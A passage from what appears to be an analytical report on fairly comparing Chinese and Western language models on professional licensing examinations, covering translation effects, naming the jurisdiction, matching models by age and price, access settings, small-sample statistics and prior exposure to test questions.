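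One doctor also took the test, in Chinese, and scored 81.3%. Qwen scored 5 points higher, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.020), but the calculation accounts only for chance variation in the questions, not for differences between doctors. Another specialist might have scored 75% or 90%. Four models are also too few to represent two countries' developers, and newer versions have since replaced all of them.

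### How much the language matters for other models

Taiwan's licensing examinations make it possible to test language and local rules separately, because people in Taiwan write Chinese but the territory has its own statutes, courts and examining authority. Taiwan uses Traditional characters and the mainland uses Simplified ones, but a computer can convert most text from one to the other character by character.

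Vocabulary is harder to convert. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, give the example of a computer mouse, which is 鼠标 on the mainland and 滑鼠 in Taiwan. They gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in the two places. Nearly all of the models produced the right regional word more often in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional, where they were also more likely to use the other region's word.

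A difference in Chinese script need not prevent a model from understanding an examination question. In *EMPEC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected 157,803 questions from Taiwan's examinations for 20 health professions and tested models on 8,000 of them. Converting the questions from Traditional to Simplified characters had a negligible effect on performance, while translating them into English had a large effect.

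| Model | Developer | Traditional Chinese (%) | English (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 75.35 | 77.10 | +1.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | Meta | 51.41 | 58.26 | +6.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral | 37.44 | 49.70 | +12.26 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Alibaba | 50.79 | 41.08 | −9.71 |
| InternLM2-7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 54.50 | 45.06 | −9.44 |
| Yi-6B | 01.AI | 38.79 | 49.79 | +11.00 |

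Llama and Qwen scored almost the same in Chinese, but Llama led by 17 points on the same questions in English. Luo and colleagues had removed subjects that applied only locally, such as pharmaceutical regulation, so most of this difference probably comes from language. The Chinese-built Yi gained as much from the switch to English as the Western models did, so a developer's location does not reliably predict which language its model performs better in.

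Translation can expose a gap in knowledge, as the results for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine show. Translating the questions into English raised Llama's overall score by nearly 7 points but lowered its score in this subject from 34.3% to 32.5%. GPT-4 scored 50.1% in Chinese and 51.6% in English, while a larger Qwen model scored 63.3% in Chinese. Translation should have helped GPT-4 more if its difficulty had been reading Chinese.

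All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Current models depend much less on the language of the question. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (2026), 11 models answered 150 yes-or-no questions with 95.3% accuracy in English and 93.8% in Chinese. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, but the oncology results also show changes of less than 5 points. Language alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap like the one in *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question set* (2026), where DeepSeek scored 99.8% in Chinese and GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%.

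Researchers often summarise bilingual tests by reporting whether language had a "main effect", the average change across all models. Tang, Chen and Wang found no significant main effect on Chinese medical licensing questions. A comparison between countries needs the change for each group instead, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. If Western models gained 5 points in English and Chinese models lost 5, the main effect would be zero, but the gap between them would change by 10 points.

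### The same language under different laws

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) contains 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official legal examinations of 2020 to 2024. The questions cover 18 professional fields, and 92.3% concern Taiwan's law, which developed under strong German and Japanese influence. A lawyer from Beijing could read most of them easily but still fail the examination for lack of knowledge of Taiwan's law.

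| Model | Developer | Released | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | August 2024 | 66.2 |
| Llama-Taiwan-70B | Built on Meta's Llama 3 | April 2024 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 60.5 |

If Chinese models led on mainland examinations only because they read Chinese better, they should also lead on Taiwan's. In Taiwan's, Qwen trailed Claude by 12 points and GPT-5 by 8, so a good command of Chinese was evidently not enough. The comparison is not quite fair to Chinese models, since Qwen was several months older and Alibaba was the only mainland developer in the test. Chen and colleagues also had these models write essays for the bar examination. Qwen received the highest total, although the two AI graders marked more of GPT-5's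 points as fully correct.

Llama-Taiwan, which its developers trained further on Taiwanese text, beat a Llama model almost six times its size. The extra training exposed it to both the Traditional Chinese language and Taiwanese law, so the result does not show whether the language, the legal knowledge, or both helped.

One of the questions that every model got wrong concerns a widowed parent who gave one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop, then died leaving 3 million. The correct share for the student is 2.25 million, which follows if the shop money counts as an advance on the inheritance and the study money does not. The estate is then 4.5 million, and each son's half is 2.25 million, of which the shopkeeper has already received 1.5 million. Eleven of the 13 models chose 1.5 million, which is what the student would get if neither gift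 counted or if both did. That answer therefore does not show whether a model applied another country's rule, failed to recall Taiwan's, or simply split the cash.

A full test would also give the same dated models a mainland law exam. If the scores were on a common scale such as log-odds, any drop in the Chinese models' lead from the mainland exam to the Taiwanese one would then come mainly from the change of law. The Chinese models might not lead on the mainland exam, however. In *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates consultations between a lawyer and a client, GPT-5.5 ranked first on Chinese law with a score of 0.612, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.500.

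### What translation can break

A translated question is useful only if it tests the same thing as the original. Legal terms are often hard to translate because a statute may define a term that exists in no other country. Chen and colleagues had Claude translate the 2024 questions into English, using an official glossary from Taiwan's judiciary, and into Simplified Chinese. They report results for GPT-4o, whose average score hardly changed. In English it improved on the law that requires public servants to declare their property, which draws heavily on American ethics legislation, so its terms have exact English equivalents. It did worse on tax, border control and other areas with many local numerical thresholds.

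In the Simplified version, Claude often replaced formal legal terms with everyday ones. GPT-4o then did better on estate and gift tax and worse on the rules for assessing business income tax, where the meaning depends on the technical terms. The change in wording plausibly explains both results, but Chen and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing them, and most individual laws appear in only a few questions. The Simplified version also changed more than the script, unlike the automatic conversion in the health examinations.

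Translation can also add or remove clues. The Chinese word for leukaemia, 白血病, means "white blood disease", which nearly gives away the answer to a question about which illness affects the white blood cells. The English word helps only readers who know some Greek. English distinguishes "which of these is" from "which of these are", so a careless translation into English can reveal whether more than one option is correct. A translator who has seen the answer key may also word the correct option more precisely than the others.

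Machine translation is cheap, and the evidence that it preserves model rankings is fairly encouraging. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found that every model scored lower on average with machine translations than with human ones, but the ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.97). In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), two models did no worse on machine-translated school questions than on the official human translations. Neither result guarantees that a tax code will be translated accurately. A model that translates the test should also not be tested on it, as GPT-4 was in the study by Luo and colleagues. They write in one place that experts reviewed part of the test's English version and in another that no experts examined it, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the English scores.

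The standard advice comes from the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Its 18 guidelines cover preconditions, test development, confirmation, administration, scoring and documentation. They are meant for tests of people, but most of the procedure also applies to models.

Independent review is the most important safeguard. The reviewer should know the profession and both languages, and should answer the translated question before seeing the answer key. If the official answer no longer follows from the translated question, the translation is faulty. The oncology researchers had an independent reviewer from the right specialty, which many studies lack.

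Back-translation is another common check. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the English version back into Chinese, and the researchers compare the two Chinese texts. This catches omissions and reversed meanings, but it can miss a clumsy literal translation because the literal wording often converts back exactly. Survey researchers used to recommend back-translation but now prefer to have a team of translators work on the text and resolve their differences together.

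Researchers can also test language models on both the original Chinese questions and the back-translated ones. Both versions are in Chinese, so a lower score on the back-translated questions measures damage from translation, not the effect of language. The universal questions provide a second control. If a Western model scores higher in English than in Chinese on universal questions but not on local ones, it probably handles English better but lacks knowledge of the local rules.

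Even a perfectly translated examination still tests knowledge of the country it was written for. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) notes that, in Hupkes and Bogoychev's data, scores on locally written and translated questions differed by more than 20 points for some models and languages. A researcher who wants to measure knowledge of China has to start with locally written Chinese questions.

### Naming the jurisdiction

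Changing the language of a question can unintentionally change which country's rules a model describes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts described American rules and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts described China's. All seven models leaned the same way. The three Chinese models described American rules in 81% of their English answers, more often than the American models did.

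These prompts were much shorter than examination questions, and one person labelled nearly all the answers, though a second agreed on 83% of a sample. Translating an examination still carries a clear risk, because it can remove a clue about the country. A Chinese question about a notice period may not mention China, because every candidate knows which law applies. In English, the same model may answer correctly for the United States and be marked wrong. The researcher would then wrongly report a language effect or a gap in knowledge. Converting a Taiwanese question to Simplified characters could cause a similar error by suggesting mainland law.

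When a question doesn't name a country, small details can indicate which one it is about. The grading rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of questions from people seeking information, treat a currency or the name of a public programme as a sign of the country. A translator who changes yuan to dollars for the reader's convenience may therefore make a question about China look like one about the United States.

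The remedy is again to name the country in the prompt, with a sentence such as "Answer according to the law in force in mainland China on 1 June 2025." The sentence should give the jurisdiction, meaning the territory whose rules apply, because "Chinese law" could be ambiguous in a question from Taiwan or Hong Kong. It should also give a date, because statutes and guidelines change. Every model should receive the same sentence in every language version.

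If a question doesn't name the jurisdiction, the score reflects both whether the model knows the rule and whether it guesses the intended country. Naming the jurisdiction removes the guess, so an answer based on another country's rule is wrong, and the score depends on knowing the rule and following the instruction. This doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge, as GPT-5's errors in radiation oncology show. It also makes the test less like ordinary use, since people often forget to say where they live.

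Testing each question in three versions would separate these problems: one without a country, one that names the country, and one that also includes the relevant rule. If a model improves when the country is named, it was answering for the wrong country. If it improves only when given the rule, it lacked the rule or failed to retrieve it. If it still fails, it has trouble applying the rule or interpreting the question.

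Recent models can do very well when they know which jurisdiction a question concerns. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. When the questions named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max answered every question on Chinese and Californian law correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.1% on Chinese law and 85.7% on Californian law. These scores probably understate the differences between models. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on its answer, which removed the questions on which Chinese and Western models were most likely to disagree.

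In a harder task, the models had to match legal conclusions to their jurisdictions. GPT-5.6 got all three jurisdictions right in only 43.7% of cases, compared with 71.8% for Qwen and 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 may have confused the legal systems. But its scores for the individual jurisdictions were almost as low, between 46.6% and 50.7%, so it tended to get a whole case right or a whole case wrong. That pattern could also come from answers in a format the scoring program did not accept. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show which explanation is right.

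## A balanced set of models

Many studies include equal numbers of Chinese and Western models. The social work study included four of each, and the radiation oncology study included two of each.

A benchmark with equal numbers of Western and Chinese models can still be unbalanced if the models are from different tiers. The oncology study tested Alibaba's flagship, Qwen 3 Max, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a version built for speed, although Google also offered the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen's lead of nearly 4 points over Gemini therefore reflects both the difference between the developers and the difference between a large model and a lighter one.

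### Which models to compare

A model's age matters a great deal because developers replace their models every few months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. A study comparing those two models would have found China and America tied, even though the best American model available that April was clearly ahead.

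Size is harder to match because the developers of closed models rarely publish the number of parameters, so price is the usual substitute. To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American counterpart to DeepSeek V4 Pro and dropped every model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The table compares DeepSeek's results with those of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

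| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (%) | 90 | 87 | 96 |
| Olympiad science problems (%) | 74 | 74 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (%) | 44 | 41 | 78 |
| Overall ability (CAISI's scale) | 800 | 749 | 1260 |

DeepSeek is level with or slightly ahead of the similarly priced mini model, and behind GPT-5.5 in every row of the table. The overall figures come from the Rasch model, rescaled so that a 200-point lead means roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's odds are about a third higher than the mini model's, and GPT-5.5's are about 12 times DeepSeek's. A firm with a fixed budget needs the comparison at a similar price, while a government that wants to know who is ahead needs the comparison with GPT-5.5.

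Token prices are only a rough guide to what a test costs. DeepSeek cost more than GPT-5.4 mini for input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) and less for output ($3.48 against $4.50). On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's total cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it, depending on the benchmark. Each model's total cost for the whole examination is a better figure to report.

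Matching models on general ability helps when measuring home advantage, because two models of similar general strength should differ on a Chinese examination mainly in their knowledge of China. But when a researcher wants to measure the overall lead, choosing a Chinese and a Western model with equal scores on general benchmarks removes most of the difference between them.

A further problem is that most leading Chinese models have public weights and most leading American ones do not. *TaxPraBen*, a benchmark of Chinese tax practice, tested 19 models and found that all the large closed ones did very well, while Chinese models such as Qwen2.5 generally beat multilingual ones. Both findings could be true if Chinese models led only among the small open models. An average for each country would hide that pattern, so a fair benchmark should compare open and closed models separately.

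Sometimes a model is missing from a comparison for reasons unrelated to its quality. HKU Business School left Meta's Llama 4 out of a comparison of Chinese and American models because of constraints on running it locally. In June 2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 to American citizens and Anthropic suspended access to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. A study that week could have included the newest Chinese model but would have lacked one of the strongest American ones. Such a study should name the missing model and explain why it was left out.

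### How the models run

The same model can score differently depending on how a researcher accesses it and which settings are on. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models describe these choices in detail. GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the newest Chinese model on the list of updates from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of access conditions.

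CAISI sent questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models on the companies' servers through a programming interface (API). It downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud servers. This difference in conditions was unavoidable because the American weights are not public. CAISI warns that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

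Running downloaded weights can also introduce mistakes. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version. To check that neither the compression nor its set-up had damaged the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. Any researcher who hosts a model should do the same, because a faulty installation can lower the model's scores and be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

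The prompt also affects scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 0.9 to 1.4 points on the three tests, so a plainer prompt could have turned a near tie into a visible lead for GPT-5.5. A researcher can use the same prompt for every model or the one each developer recommends. Testing both ways would show whether the choice affects the ranking.

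Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. CAISI lists it for each model in the DeepSeek evaluation: "max" for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and "xhigh" for the OpenAI models. Each developer chooses its own names for the settings, so two models at "max" may reason for very different lengths of time. In the HKU comparison, Doubao 1.5 Pro Thinking came first with 93 points, closely followed by GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software sets the amount of reasoning for each question. The small gap may be due to the modes as much as to the models. A fair test would run every model at its highest setting and report the tokens used, or give all of them the same token limit.

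Web search should be off in a test of a model's own knowledge, because a model with search may find the examination paper and its answers. The oncology researchers switched off search and memory on the models' chat pages, but a chat page may still add instructions that the user cannot see. An API gives researchers more control and usually lets them request a version of the model from a specific date. But if the claim is about what a doctor gets from the public website, researchers should test the chat page with its normal settings.

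Content filters are easy to overlook in an examination study. For its capability tests, CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards on American models to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capability. The refusals that a model learns in training are separate and stayed in place. The public versions have the safeguards on, so a customer could get lower scores than CAISI did.

Filters can also depend on the language. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If such a model refused some questions only in Chinese, a researcher could mistake the refusals for a language effect. Few questions about drug doses would trigger a political filter, but some about social policy might. The researcher should count refusals separately for each model and language, and calculate the scores with and without them.

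Means of access can change within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, to test and strengthen its safety controls, so nobody outside the company could run it on their own machines during that time. The version number matters as well. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains, including a 50% improvement on the company's own coding benchmark, come from later training. The two versions might recall regulations equally well but perform quite differently on a long task, so "GLM-5" does not identify the model precisely enough.

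### Who chooses the comparison

Even a careful test is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which models it used. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a joint American and British study in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models that the study did not name. CAISI (2026) gives Kimi's score as 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

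In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report of the same month, the named American models scored 57.2% (Mythos Preview), 40.7% (GPT-5.5) and 38.1% (Opus 4.8) on ExploitBench. Kimi was 44 points behind the unnamed models but only 6 behind Opus 4.8, if both reports used the same conditions. The larger gap may be correct for the strongest existing models, but without their names, a reader cannot tell whether a customer could use them, or how old or expensive they were.

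CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary said in a NIST press release on its first evaluation of DeepSeek that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Developers have an interest too. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, whereas on CAISI's it matched one that was eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good defence against picking favourable ones. Researchers should also commit to their list of models before seeing the results.

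### QualBench and the word "consistently"

*QualBench* (Hong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese and Western models on more professions than most studies cover. Its 17,298 questions come from 24 Chinese qualifications in six fields: production safety, fire safety, civil engineering, oil and gas, economics and finance, and banking and insurance. Some questions have one correct option, some have several, and some are true-or-false.

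Hong and colleagues describe Chinese models as "consistently surpassing" non-Chinese ones, and point out that Qwen2.5 beat the more advanced GPT-4o. The second claim is well supported. In an earlier version of the paper, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good desktop computer, scored 75.26%, while GPT-4o scored 61.61%.

The scores contradict the first claim. The other four Chinese models scored between 43.6% and 51.8%, and even GPT-3.5, by far the older of the two OpenAI models, scored 56.96%. The paper's examples show answers from five Chinese models and four Western ones, giving 20 possible pairings. The Western model won at least eight of these, since both OpenAI models outscored the four weaker Chinese models. Chinese models could have won consistently only against the two small Western models, Mistral-7B and Llama-7B.

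The set was also unbalanced in the type and age of its models. OpenAI's models were large commercial products, while the Chinese ones were small models with public weights, which makes Qwen's result more impressive and the other four less surprising. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, about a year after Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3, two of the weaker Chinese models. Part of Qwen's lead over those two may be due to a year of progress.

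That leaves a strong result for one Alibaba model. The test of traditional Chinese medicine, in which Alibaba was the only Chinese developer represented, gave a similar result. Neither study gives much reason to expect a model from Baichuan or Tencent to do as well.

Hong and colleagues also sorted 1,200 wrong answers into five types of error. They attribute much of the gap between the two groups to questions about Chinese regulations and national institutions. This is plausible, although not every local question separates the groups. One of their examples concerns a Beijing rule on how close rescue equipment must be to people working in confined spaces. The correct distance is 400 metres, and all nine models got it wrong. Three Chinese and three Western models chose 200 metres.

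Another example is calculating how much nitrogen to add to 55 litres of air to lower the oxygen from 21% to 11%. The answer is 50 litres in any country, and again all nine models got it wrong. Because these are examples of errors, they do not show how often each group failed. They do show that QualBench contains both local and universal questions and combines them in its overall scores.

### What four models a side can show

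In QualBench, one model accounts for the Chinese lead over GPT-4o. On the social work law paper, the Chinese lead came from ERNIE (84) and Qwen (83). Claude scored 73, DeepSeek and Gemini 71 each, GPT-4o 69.5, Moonshot somewhat lower, and Mistral 62. The median of the other two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is slightly below the Western median.

A rank test measures how likely such a result would be if the country made no difference. It ranks the eight models from best to worst and compares the real labelling with all 70 ways of labelling four of them "Chinese". The real Chinese models have ranks 1, 2, 4.5 (a tie) and 7, which add up to 14.5. The average total across all labellings is 18. The total is at least 3.5 away from 18 in 28 of the 70 labellings, so random labels would give a difference at least this large 40% of the time (two-sided p = 0.40).

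A p-value of 0.40 does not show that the two groups are equal. With eight models, the test has little power. Its smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, when every model in one group outscores every model in the other. If a single pair is out of order, the p-value rises to 4/70, or 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also uses only ranks, so it does not account for the size of the gaps, such as the 10 points between Qwen and Claude.

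| Models on each side | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With two or three models a side, no result can reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, however large the gap. Five or more a side can give quite strong evidence if every model in one group outscores every model in the other. Liu and colleagues found something close to this when they tested ten models on Chinese culture. They report that the Chinese models got every multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank question right, and that no American model got a perfect score on either type. With five models on each side, complete separation has a p-value of 0.008, and with three against seven it would still be 0.017. The American models' scores varied widely, however. Grok 4 got only 75.7% of the fill-in-the-blank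 questions right, so the average gap depends heavily on whether a study includes it.

### Why more questions do not replace more models

The oncology researchers reported that the two Chinese models together outscored the two Western ones by 6.9 points, with P below 0.0001. According to the table, a rank test with two models on each side cannot give a P value below 0.33. Both calculations can be right because they test different things.

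The study's P value applies only to the four models tested. With 562 questions, luck in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs. But two models per group are too few to show whether Chinese or Western models do better in general. GPT-5 and Gemini, both Western, differ by 7.5 points, which is more than the gap between the groups, so replacing one of them could erase the Chinese lead or double it.

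Suppose a researcher tests n models on each side with m questions. Models from the same side differ in true ability with a standard deviation of s, and e is the standard deviation of the result on a single question. The standard error of the gap between the groups is then roughly

√[(2 / n) × (s² + e² / m)].

Adding questions reduces only the second term. If s is 5 points and the models get about 75% right, four models a side and 80 questions give a standard error of 4.9 points. Using 8,000 questions reduces it only to 3.6, while keeping the 80 questions and testing 16 models a side reduces it to 2.5. These figures are approximate because the models all answer the same questions and their errors are partly shared.

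A mixed-effects regression can include both sources of variation. In a simple version, for model j and question i,

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × Cⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ,

where C is 1 for a Chinese model and 0 for a Western one. The coefficient b is the gap between the groups. The term u, a random effect for questions, allows some questions to be easier than others. The term v, a random effect for systems, allows models from the same country to differ in ability. The oncology regression also had a term for language, but it left out v. It therefore treated every difference between the pairs as a difference between countries. A fuller model would also let the gap b vary from question to question, since a local question may favour one side and a universal question neither.

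With only two models per side, the data can hardly show how much models from the same country vary, so even the better regression would give an imprecise estimate. A rough substitute, an ordinary t-test that treats each model's total score as a single observation, gives a gap of 6.9 points with a p-value of 0.21 and a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +23 points. The data are therefore compatible with a large Chinese lead and with a Western one. Whether the finding looks certain or very uncertain depends on the choice of statistical model, and NIST's AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of such tests, argues that evaluators should state explicitly which one they use.

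A convincing comparison of Western and Chinese models as groups may need more independent models than exist. If the gap between the groups is as large as the typical spread within them, a study needs about 17 models from each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. On the social work law paper, the gap and the spread were both around 7 points. China may have 17 independent developers of serious models, but the West barely has that many. Adding several versions of Qwen or GPT would not solve the problem, because models from one developer share much of their training.

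A study of every leading developer's flagship has no sampling error from models if it claims only that the Chinese flagships of December 2026 did better on a certain examination, since it tests the whole population. But most readers take away a broader claim, that a Chinese model will do better because it is Chinese. The tested flagships are only a sample for that claim, because it also covers next year's models.

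### What the national labels mean

A developer's location is at best an indirect cause of what its model knows. It is correlated with the text a company can easily collect, the customers it serves, the rules it must obey and the computing power it can buy. Any of these could produce a lead on a Chinese licensing examination. In QualBench, the best and worst Chinese models were more than 30 points apart, over twice the gap between Qwen and GPT-4o, so the developer's country left most of the variation in scores unexplained.

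The two groups also learn from each other. Developers can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in its joint report that much of Chinese models' apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American ones, and that American firms help supply the Chinese models' training data. The committee wants an American alternative, so it is not a neutral judge of what Chinese developers achieved themselves. But even moderate distillation would affect a comparison. A Chinese model that learned medicine partly from an American model's answers may do well on the American examination for that reason, and the two models would no longer be independent observations.

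Shared public text has a similar effect, and it may explain why the Chinese models in Wang and Suresh's test described American rules so often in English. The six QualBench models that chose 200 metres may also have learned from the same sources, though 200 may simply look like a reasonable distance. Comparing which wrong options models choose, not just which questions they miss, would help detect common training.

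Western models are no more uniform than Chinese ones. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, asked in Chinese and in English. France's Mistral Large 3 passed four in Chinese and three in English, closer to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (three and two) than to GPT-5.2, which passed all ten in both. America's Grok 3 and China's MiniMax M2 each passed five in Chinese and six in English. The test is small and political, and it measures something quite different from professional knowledge. Still, researchers who use Mistral as one of four Western models should not assume that it behaves like the other three.

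Some models fit neither label. Llama-Taiwan, for example, has an American base model and was trained further on Taiwanese text. Such models are useful for finding what causes differences in scores, because the base stays the same while the added text changes.

These doubts about causes matter to anyone who uses the result to judge a country's research or to predict how the next model will perform, but they matter little to a buyer such as the Chengdu hospital.

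### A matched set for December 2026

Matching models in pairs makes better use of a small sample. Each pair contains a Chinese and a Western model of similar age, with the same kind of access and a similar price or role. The researcher calculates the difference in score within each pair, then checks whether the same side leads across pairs. This largely removes the effect of differences in age and size. Each developer should appear only once so that the pairs are reasonably independent.

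If country made no difference, either model in a pair would be equally likely to score higher. With k pairs, the chance that the same side wins all of them would be 2 / 2ᵏ. This is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so at least six pairs are needed to meet the usual 0.05 threshold. With nine pairs, a side can lose one and the p-value is still 0.039.

| Chinese model | Western model | Basis for the match |
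|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon's Ergo | Strongest public weights on each side |
| Alibaba's current Qwen Max | OpenAI's current flagship | Closed flagships |
| ByteDance's current Doubao flagship | Google's current Gemini flagship | Closed flagships |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Anthropic's current small Claude | Fast, cheaper versions |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Mistral's largest current open model | Public weights |
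| Baidu's current ERNIE | xAI's current Grok | Models on the developer's servers |

The first pair, Kimi and Ergo, is the closest match because the two models are close on the Progress Index and the researcher can run both on the same machines. The other pairs need checking before the test. If the small Claude costs several times as much as DeepSeek's Flash model for the same examination, another developer's small model would be a better match for Flash.

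The table omits Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in December, because no Chinese model matched it in general ability. If it were paired with a weaker model, a gap in their scores could reflect overall strength rather than home advantage. A researcher who wants to know which country has the best model should include it and compare it with the strongest Chinese model, regardless of price.

All twelve models should take both countries' examinations within the same two or three weeks. The researcher should publish the list of models before testing begins and record each one's exact version, test date, access route, reasoning setting, prompt, total cost and refusals. If a developer withdraws a model partway through, the researcher should also drop its partner from the paired analysis and report the partner's score separately.

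## Prior exposure to the questions

A comparison between two models of the same age and price may still be unfair, because one model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers. This is called prior exposure, or contamination. It matters because examiners set 600 questions to estimate how a candidate would do on the thousands of others they could have asked. A candidate who had memorised those 600 answers could score 100% while knowing very little medicine.

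### Degrees of exposure

Prior exposure is most serious when the training data contain the exact question with its answer. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) distinguished this from exposure to the question alone and found that most models scored highest on questions that had appeared online with their answers.

A milder case is when a model has seen a close variant of a test question, such as the same question with a different patient, a translation, or a worked solution from a study site. Such variants spread easily. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* compared 30,058 candidate training examples for a medical model with ten public medical tests and removed 4,015 (13.4%) that overlapped with a test question. Only 188 of those were exact matches. About two-thirds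 of the removed examples came from material based on the American medical licensing examination.

The mildest case is the textbook on which the question is based. Human candidates learn from it too, and nobody calls that cheating.

It is reasonable to call prior exposure fair if it would also help a model answer new questions on the same syllabus. Exposure to the exact questions makes a score unfair because a memorised answer doesn't help with new ones, whereas knowledge from a textbook does. Exposure to close variants may be fair or unfair. A model that has seen many questions on dividing an estate may have learned the rule, which is also why students practise on past papers. But a model that has only learned to match a certain patient's story with option D can't use that to answer other questions.

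Students also see past papers, but examiners then set them a new one so that nobody can have seen the questions. A model that takes the 2021 paper in 2025 may already have seen its questions, an advantage that no candidate had in 2021.

### Do Chinese models see more Chinese questions?

Chinese models may be more likely to have trained on Chinese exam papers, which circulate on Chinese websites, and Western models on American ones. Li and colleagues found 616 of 1,346 questions (45.8%) from C-Eval, the Chinese benchmark of school and professional subjects, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The share was 29.1% for MMLU, which is mostly American.

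It is largely conjecture that Chinese developers trained their models on more of the Chinese questions than American developers did. American developers can also download Common Crawl. *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* considers past examination questions likely to be in the training data, but its researchers could not obtain the complete training data of any model they reviewed. A very high score, such as DeepSeek's 99.8% on preparation questions for radiation technologists, is a reason to check for prior exposure but is not evidence of it.

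The best indirect evidence comes from comparing each model's accuracy on the C-Eval questions that Li and colleagues found online with its accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Not found online (%) | Found online (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B (01.AI) | 67.18 | 80.03 | +12.85 |
| Qwen-7B (Alibaba) | 56.19 | 61.69 | +5.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B (Baichuan) | 55.08 | 56.49 | +1.41 |
| Llama-2-7B (Meta) | 31.35 | 33.44 | +2.09 |
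| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 47.15 | 45.45 | −1.70 |

Suppose a share e of the questions is exposed, and a model's accuracy is a on the unexposed questions and b on the exposed ones. Exposure then raises its overall accuracy by e × (b − a). For Yi, the increase is 0.458 × 12.85, or about 6 points. Yi leads Mistral by 20 points on the questions not found online and by almost 35 on those found online.

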